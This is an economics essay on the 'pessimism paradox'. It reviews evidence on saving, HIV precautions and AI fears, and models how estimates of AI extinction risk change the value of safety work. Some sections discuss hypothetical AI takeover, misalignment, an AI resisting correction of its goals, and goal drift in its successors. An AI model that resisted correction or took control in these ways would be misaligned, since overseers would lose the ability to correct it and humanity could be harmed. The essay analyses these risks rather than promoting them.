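The remaining paradox concerns measures that people expect to have only a small or temporary effect in a world that stays dangerous. As a remedy, Growiec and Prettner propose building more foresight into institutions, for example through binding treaties on weapons and international coordination on AI safety. They do not explain how an impatient public would come to accept such institutions.

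### Saving under threat

Economists have looked for the effect of danger on patience, the first half of the argument, in what people do with their money. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) proposed that the threat of nuclear war had shortened Americans' horizons and made them save less. Slemrod added a measure of the threat to a standard equation for predicting private saving in the postwar United States. One measure was the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which its editors set closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war.

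All the tests indicated a large and statistically significant effect on saving, but Slemrod did not consider them conclusive. His caution was justified, because the editors move the clock only every few years, so one country's postwar history contains few separate changes in the threat, and many other things that affect saving changed over the same period.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Fear of war had been common enough to matter for the whole economy. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, and by 1989 this had fallen to 29%. In the 1990 surveys, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, were more likely to be drawing down their savings, and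 had less ambitious saving plans. The pattern survived controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, though some unmeasured gloominess could still explain both the fear and the lower saving.

Even if fear of war does reduce saving, it may not reduce support for preventing war. People who expect a war have less reason to save for a retirement they may not live to see, but they still have reason to support a treaty that would keep them alive. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped paying into a retirement account about ten years ago and now thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, and says "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality." One campaigner is hardly typical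 of the public, but the selfish person in the table would behave the same way when considering a short-term cut in a very high risk.

Danger can also make people impatient without any calculation about survival. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) studied the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, using a Bank of Italy survey that had questioned the same households before and after it. The paper compared households that felt the earthquake but suffered no damage with others at a similar distance from the epicenter that felt nothing. The households that felt it gave more impatient answers to a question about money now or later. Those with enough savings to draw on also spent about €175 (11%) more a month on nondurable goods. The higher spending lasted for at least three years and used up part of their savings.

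Fear of an early death cannot explain a change this large. Molnar and colleagues calculated that a 40-year-old would have had to lose half of their remaining life expectancy to become that much more impatient. Stress fits the evidence better, because the change was greatest among elderly people and those in poor health. The study therefore supports the idea that danger makes people impatient, but through a different mechanism from Growiec and Prettner's. It is also unclear how general the effect is. Molnar and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the civil war in Burundi made survivors less patient, while the Indian Ocean tsunami made people in Sri Lanka more patient.

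The Italian households that experienced earthquakes did not buy more disaster insurance. Molnar and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not raised their estimates of disaster risk, rather than that they were neglecting the future. Insurance also only compensates people after an earthquake, so whether they buy it is weak evidence of whether they would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

### Precaution against HIV

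Oster (2012), in *HIV and sexual behavior change*, comes closer to the question because it measures how people guard against the danger itself. It uses surveys of about 193,000 people in 14 sub-Saharan African countries between 2001 and 2007. Risky sex was, if anything, more common where more people had HIV, but this comparison cannot show how people respond to the virus, because risky sex also spreads it.

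Oster got around the problem by using each place's distance from the likely origin of the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus reached nearby places earlier, so they tend to have higher HIV rates, but before the epidemic, sexual behavior there was not noticeably different from that in more distant places. By this estimate, doubling the share of people with HIV cut married people's chance of having several partners by 20%, and their chance of having several partners without using a condom by 30%. Unmarried people showed no significant change.

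Oster's theory explains why some people would respond more than others. Life has two periods, and an uninfected person has a probability *p* of reaching the second. If *h* is the share of people with HIV, *k* the chance of catching it from an infected partner and *u* the value of the second period, each extra partner in the first period costs about

*p* × *k* × *h* × *u*.

Risky sex takes away more expected years of life where HIV is more common, and fewer where people are more likely to die of something else. Oster gives the example of two men who, without HIV, would live another 11 and 50 years. HIV kills about ten years after infection, so catching it would shorten the first man's life by one year and the second's by forty.

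The data are broadly consistent with this. People changed their behavior less where malaria was common and where more young children died. Oster uses child deaths as a sign of high adult mortality from causes other than HIV. HIV led to a sizable fall in risky sex in areas without malaria, but the estimates show an increase in areas with a lot of malaria. Where many women died in childbirth, young women responded less relative to older women than young men did relative to older men.

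Malaria causes only about 3% of non-HIV deaths among adults, which seems too few to turn a fall in risky behavior into a rise, so something else about malarial areas may contribute to the malaria result. Childbirth is a better test because it accounts for about 30% of non-HIV deaths among women of childbearing age.

Oster presents the findings as evidence for the theory of competing mortality risks, and they also fit Ng's distinction between risks people can control and risks they cannot. People took more care to avoid a danger when that danger was greater, and less care when they faced other dangers too. By analogy, people who fear only AI should be more willing to act against it than people who expect that AI, nuclear war or plague will destroy humanity.

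The analogy is limited in an important way, because a married person who gives up other partners gets much of the benefit personally. A citizen who donates to prevent extinction bears the whole cost, hardly changes the odds, and shares any benefit with eight billion others. Someone might therefore donate nothing and still vote for a tax that made everyone contribute, so we can't judge from people's private precautions how much they would support such a tax.

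### Fears about AI

Recent research on AI has mostly focused on jobs. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) used surveys of about 1,300 American household heads from December 2024 and December 2025, and analyzed only those who were employed. After controlling for income, age and other factors, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year.

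This resembles the nuclear result, but the usual theory predicts that someone who expects to lose a job and live on afterwards will save more for the bad years. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that many worried workers were already short of money or expected to be soon. Lower saving among people who fear AI is therefore weak evidence that they expect the world to end.

Evidence on policy is more relevant to collective prevention. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which 2,440 American adults took a survey about automation. Those who read about rapid progress in AI models expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences barely changed. Expecting the threat sooner had little effect on their demand for action, but the threat was unemployment rather than extinction, and their expectations shifted only slightly.

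In surveys, people who fear losing control of AI are more likely to support stricter regulation. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought current regulation was not strict enough had a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for those who thought it appropriate. This correlation may arise because fear leads people to want regulation, or because people who distrust technology companies are inclined to both. But one would not expect it if fear usually led to resignation.

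Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, and the share who agreed at all rose from 93% to 96%.

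The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speech may feel pressure to agree with it. The survey also asked them to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, so they were estimating the danger of doing little. They could believe in a very high risk and still expect prevention to work, which is Growiec and Prettner's exception. They could also agree with a statement without giving anything up. A better test would give randomly chosen groups different estimates of the risk, vary whether the danger seems avoidable, and ask how much tax each group would pay to reduce it.

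## Should people who fear AI value reducing the risk less?

Even before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%. Thorstad's reasoning implies that people with such fears may have less to gain from preventing a catastrophe than people who think AI is fairly safe. Whether they do depends on how dangerous they expect the world to be after advanced AI arrives, which estimates of AI risk almost never cover.

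### What the estimates cover

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared 1,321 researchers' estimates of the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment with those of 241 language models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk questioned the models in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and their answers varied far less. Kauk doubts that the models' estimates are independent judgments, because their training data probably included surveys like this one.

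The question set no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% among researchers asked about only the next 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, all versions of the question produced similar answers.

Taken literally, the two means leave less than two percentage points of risk for all the time after the first century. If AI posed a 14.4% risk in every century, a catastrophe would be certain eventually, and answers to the open-ended question should have been near 100%. The researchers' answers therefore fit a danger that comes once and passes. This is weak evidence, though, because few people carefully adjust a rough guess for the time frame.

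Public figures often give vaguer estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports both estimates without a time period, and humanity might recover from some events that fit these descriptions. Forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered a different event, the death of more than 10% of the world's population.

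Forecasts that stop at 2100 tend to be lower. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by then, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. Metaculus users may lean towards optimism, since nobody could penalize them for wrongly predicting survival if humanity went extinct. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%.

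| Who made the estimate | Risk from AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | No limit |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 14.4% (mean) | Next 100 years |
| Kauk's language models, 2026 | 10% (median) | No limit |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | About 3% | Until 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Until 2100 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Next 100 years |
| Amodei | 10 to 25% | Not stated |
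| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | Not stated |

None of these is a rate for every century, which is the only kind of estimate that makes the future short in Thorstad's models.

### Three futures after AI

Suppose a safety measure removes a tenth of the risk from AI this century. As with any temporary protection, its value is *f* × *r*₁ × *F*, so it depends on the value of what comes after this century.

AI may be a single dangerous transition, as Rendall suggested, after which the risk from all sources falls to 0.1% per century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries. Alternatively, the danger may return with each new system, so that every century carries the same risk from AI as this one. AI could also become safe while engineered pandemics and other technologies remain dangerous. If they create a risk of 20% in every later century, survival is worth only five centuries.

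The table shows what the measure is worth in each case, assuming that AI is the only danger this century.

| Risk from AI this century | One transition, then 0.1% risk per century | Same AI risk in every century | One transition, then 20% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 10 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 5,000 years | 10 years | 25 years |
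| 90% | 9,000 years | 10 years | 45 years |

If AI is a single transition, someone who puts the risk at 50% has 50 times as much reason to support the measure as someone who puts it at 1%. This holds even if the world stays dangerous for other reasons. Later danger makes the measure worth far less, but it does so equally for both of them. (If the other dangers already exist this century, the figures in the last column fall by a fifth.)

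If the danger from AI recurs every century, Ord's constant-risk model applies, and a measure that cuts this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. Removing one percentage point, by contrast, is worth a century if the AI risk is 1% in every century, and two years if it is 50%.

New AI systems arrive much more often than once a century. If a dangerous new generation arrives every ten years and each safety measure works for only one generation, removing a tenth of that generation's risk adds one year to humanity's expected future. Research that carries over to all later systems is worth more. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth adds 22 years if the risk is 5% per generation, and 111 years if it is 1%. Pessimism about AI does reduce the value of this kind of safety research, because new systems never stop being dangerous.

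The danger might also return a few times and then end. Suppose *N* generations of AI are equally dangerous and everything after them is very safe. As in the model of the dangerous period, making the current generation safer is worth most when each generation's risk is 1/*N*. The total risk is then 75% for two generations, 67% for five and 65% for ten, and it stays above 63% for any *N*. A higher estimate therefore raises the value of safety work for anyone whose estimate of the total risk is below 63%, as every figure in the table of estimates is.

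Some people are more worried than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of over 80% from the researcher Dan Hendrycks and over 95% from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If they expected several equally dangerous generations, raising their estimates further could lower the value of making the next one safer. But Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people must solve the problem on the first critical try, which makes AI a single transition, for which there is no turning point.

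### When fear of AI is a reason to expect a short future

So far, the estimate of AI risk has varied while the value of survival has stayed fixed. In practice, a reason to fear AI may also be a reason to expect danger later, which would lower the value of survival. Higher AI risk makes a proportional cut in that risk less valuable only if the value of survival falls by a larger factor than the risk rises.

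Suppose someone puts the AI risk at 10% and thinks the later risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% per century. Removing a tenth of the AI risk is worth about five centuries to them. Then they learn of a serious failure to control an AI system and double their estimate of the AI risk to 20%. If their view of later centuries doesn't change, the value doubles to about ten centuries. But the failure may also convince them that governments cannot manage any dangerous technology. If they lower their probability for the 0.1% later risk from 50% to 20%, the value falls to about four centuries.

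The reason for the fear therefore matters as well as its strength. If the first superhuman systems are dangerous because controlling them is a hard technical problem, we can infer little from that about risk in the twenty-third century, because by then people will have either solved the problem or died. Recklessness among companies and governments could easily last longer than the technical problem.

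People who fear losing control of AI may even have a reason to expect a long future. Kauk's language models chose loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of their answers, with competitive pressure a distant second. An AI that could take control from humanity would have to be extremely capable, so if people managed to align it (give it goals compatible with human flourishing), it might also be able to contain most other dangers. Someone who mainly fears that AI will help terrorists design pathogens has less reason for this optimism, because people would still know how to make the pathogens in later centuries.

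### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Carl Shulman's case for long-term stability relies partly on this possibility. The forum entry *time of perils* includes his idea that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and enforce treaties. Nick Bostrom has described a related route to safety in which AI puts civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Growiec and Prettner add that advanced AI could design vaccines and help people settle other planets, but could also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier.

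Humanity could have a moderately long future without an AI to protect it. Growiec and Prettner think natural hazards alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. Starting from 300,000 years, that leaves 3,000 to 30,000 years if humanity survives AI. Reducing AI risk from 10% to 9% would then add 30 to 300 years to humanity's expected future. To reach these figures, someone only has to believe that AI is much more dangerous than everything else and that its danger will pass.

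A much longer future would require the AI to stay aligned. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives several reasons to doubt that it would. People may discover that they were wrong about what was good for them, while the AI resists any change to its goals. It may also rewrite itself or build successors whose goals drift. If its designers forgot to include something people need, such as breathable air, the AI might seem aligned until a new technology allowed it to do without that thing. Or it might stop working after people had come to depend on it for survival.

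Growiec and Prettner call an AI corrigible if it can correct its goals as people learn more and keep them stable as it improves itself. They calculate the probability of doom as

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes them over, *p*₃ is the chance that it is misaligned from the start. If it is aligned at first, *p*₄ is the chance that it is not corrigible and eventually causes a catastrophe.

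If all four chances are one half, the total is 19%, with about 12.5 points from immediate misalignment and about 6 from later failure. A single estimate of 19% can therefore include risks that come long after the transition. If the later failure comes soon enough to destroy most of the future's value, aligning the AI at the start is worth only about half as much as it would be if such failure were impossible.

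Several advanced AIs might also share the world. Growiec and Prettner expect one of them to dominate eventually, partly because software can run copies of itself on all available hardware, and they think prolonged competition would be bad for people too. If ten rival systems each have a 0.1% chance per century of turning against humanity, and any one of them could destroy it, the total risk is about 1% per century. Cutting a 20% transition risk to 18% is then worth two centuries. With only one such system, the same cut would be worth 20 centuries. But if the other nine could reliably stop the one that turned, rivalry would make humanity safer.

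Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) leaves AI out of its discussion of how the danger might end because, according to a footnote, AI raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. This was a large omission, since Thorstad now calls the argument from AI the most popular one for the time of perils.

He did so in an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, where he said the argument needs a "singularity story". The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems' intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humanity's. Thorstad, who has written a paper against the hypothesis, wants anyone who rejects it to explain where AI would get the power to remove nearly all risk. He does not expect lasting high danger himself, because he thinks existential risk is much lower than many others believe.

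Asking for an explanation is fair, but the explanation doesn't seem to require accelerating growth. AI that inspected laboratories, detected new pathogens and verified treaties would need to be reliable, widespread and hard to subvert, and steady progress over a century or two might be enough to produce it. People who fear an AI takeover already believe AI could be extraordinarily powerful, so the question is more difficult for those who fear AI for other reasons. Both groups have a harder time explaining how the protection would last, because an AI that keeps the risk at 0.1% per century would have to keep its goals and power for about 100,000 years to deliver most of the value in the first column of the earlier table.

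### What would come after a takeover

Thorstad's models give no value, good or bad, to anything that happens after a catastrophe. That is reasonable for an asteroid impact, but an AI that had replaced humanity would still be there. It might have experiences worth having, or create other beings that did. It might also create suffering on a vast scale. If *W* is the value of the world after a takeover, the value of preventing one becomes

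V[X] = *f* × *r*₁ × (*F* − *W*).

Suppose the world after an AI takeover would be worth as much as ten present centuries, or would be as bad as ten present centuries are good. If humanity could otherwise expect 1,000 centuries, this changes the value of preventing the takeover by only 1%. If humanity could expect just five, a bad AI world would triple the value of prevention. A good one would be worth more than the human future it replaced, so preventing the takeover would do harm. How good or bad the world would be after a takeover therefore matters most to people who are pessimistic about humanity's later prospects. An AI might also outlast humanity in a dangerous world, since no disease could kill it.

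Many estimates of AI risk include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If people lived on comfortably without controlling their future, *W* could be a large share of *F*, and preventing disempowerment would be worth less.

*High risk, low reward* suggests in a footnote that reducing existential risk will not become more important on many natural ways of distinguishing extinction from other existential catastrophes. A takeover that leads to great suffering is a counterexample. But nobody has a well-supported estimate of *W*, or can even be confident whether it is positive or negative.

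### When effort seems hopeless

Some people who fear AI doubt that anyone can do much about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes several obstacles that support this view. People cannot switch off a misaligned AI after a takeover and try again, they don't know their own values precisely enough to write them down, and companies are racing to build the technology first. These are reasons to think that *f*, the share of the risk an action removes, is small, but they don't affect how long the future would be if people survived.

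Suppose survival is worth 1,000 centuries. Someone who puts the AI risk at 95% but expects a research program to remove only a thousandth of it should value the program at about one century. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the program to remove a twentieth of it should value the program at five centuries. The more frightened person has less reason to fund this program because they expect it to remove much less of the risk, not because of the pessimism paradox.

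That person may have more hope for a different remedy, such as a global agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents as necessary. If campaigning for one had a 2% chance of halving the 95% risk, it would be worth 9.5 centuries. A halt that delayed the transition by ten years without changing its risk would add only ten years of civilization. If researchers used those years to reduce the risk from 95% to 94%, they would add another ten centuries.

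Despair about solutions and Thorstad's paradox can lead people to the same decision, but different evidence should change their minds in each case. A breakthrough in alignment would matter a great deal to someone who thought the problem was hopeless, but much less to someone who expected another technology to destroy humanity in the following century.

### Counting only people now alive

Most people would want to stop AI from killing them and their children, whatever they expected to happen in the year 3000. The value of doing that depends on how much longer people alive today could expect to live, so danger in distant centuries doesn't affect it.

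The next table shows how many years survival would add to human existence at three levels of later risk. Forty years is roughly how long an average person has left to live, and 100 years covers the lives of many children and grandchildren.

| Years counted | 0.1% risk per century | 20% risk per century | Even chance of extinction every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 40 | 40 | 38 | 14 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 90 | 14 |
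| All | 100,000 | 450 | 14 |

Raising the later risk from 0.1% to 20% per century removes more than 99% of the expected future but only about 4% of the next 40 years. The paradox therefore barely applies to people now alive. If two people expect a measure to remove the same share of the risk from AI, the one who fears AI more should value the measure more. Later risk matters much to people now alive only if it is extreme, as in the last column.

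About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting a 10% risk by a tenth, or one percentage point, would save 80 million lives on average. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad said that donors can save a life now for about $5,000. At that price, saving 80 million lives would cost $400 billion, so AI safety work would be equally good value if it lowered the risk by one percentage point for the same amount. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024. To be as good value as those donations, that spending would have had to lower the risk by about 0.00045 percentage points, or 1 in 220,000. The required reduction is somewhat larger if the donations mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them.

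The benefits of preventing tropical diseases are well established, but nobody can measure such a small change in existential risk, even if it sounds easy to achieve, so Thorstad would rather fund charities that prevent them. The comparison also doesn't give present lives astronomical value. Preventing certain extinction would save eight billion people, far fewer than the 13 trillion who would be born over 1,000 more centuries at the present birth rate.

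Governments in rich countries already pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value each life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases Jones modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

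Shulman and Thornley's case for more government spending on preventing catastrophes also doesn't rely on the distant future. At Jones's value per life, lowering every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for the country.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the benefits of AI. In their model, a planner chooses between a world without an AI takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and one in which AI raises growth to 30% but may kill everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should accept AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is instead certain at a known date, the planner should accept AI only if that date is at least 196 years away.

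These results assume a θ of 1.5 (θ is the same quantity as γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model), so even explosive growth adds little to welfare. With a θ of 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction.

The 0.28% figure also depends heavily on how good life already is. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which living is no better than being dead. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level would be a dollar a year. If present consumption is only 50 times that level, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about 9%.

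The planner's willingness to pay for safety is less sensitive to this assumption. At a θ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, or about 75% with the lower starting point. The 87.5% figure is so high partly because the planner expects 30% growth to follow, so the remaining eighth of consumption would exceed today's total within seven years.

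In this model, a constant risk from other sources adds to the discount rate. A background risk of 20% per century raises the rate from 3% to about 3.2% and reduces the planner's willingness to pay from 87.5% of consumption to 86.6%. Doubling the risk from AI, from 10% to 20%, raises willingness to pay to 98%.
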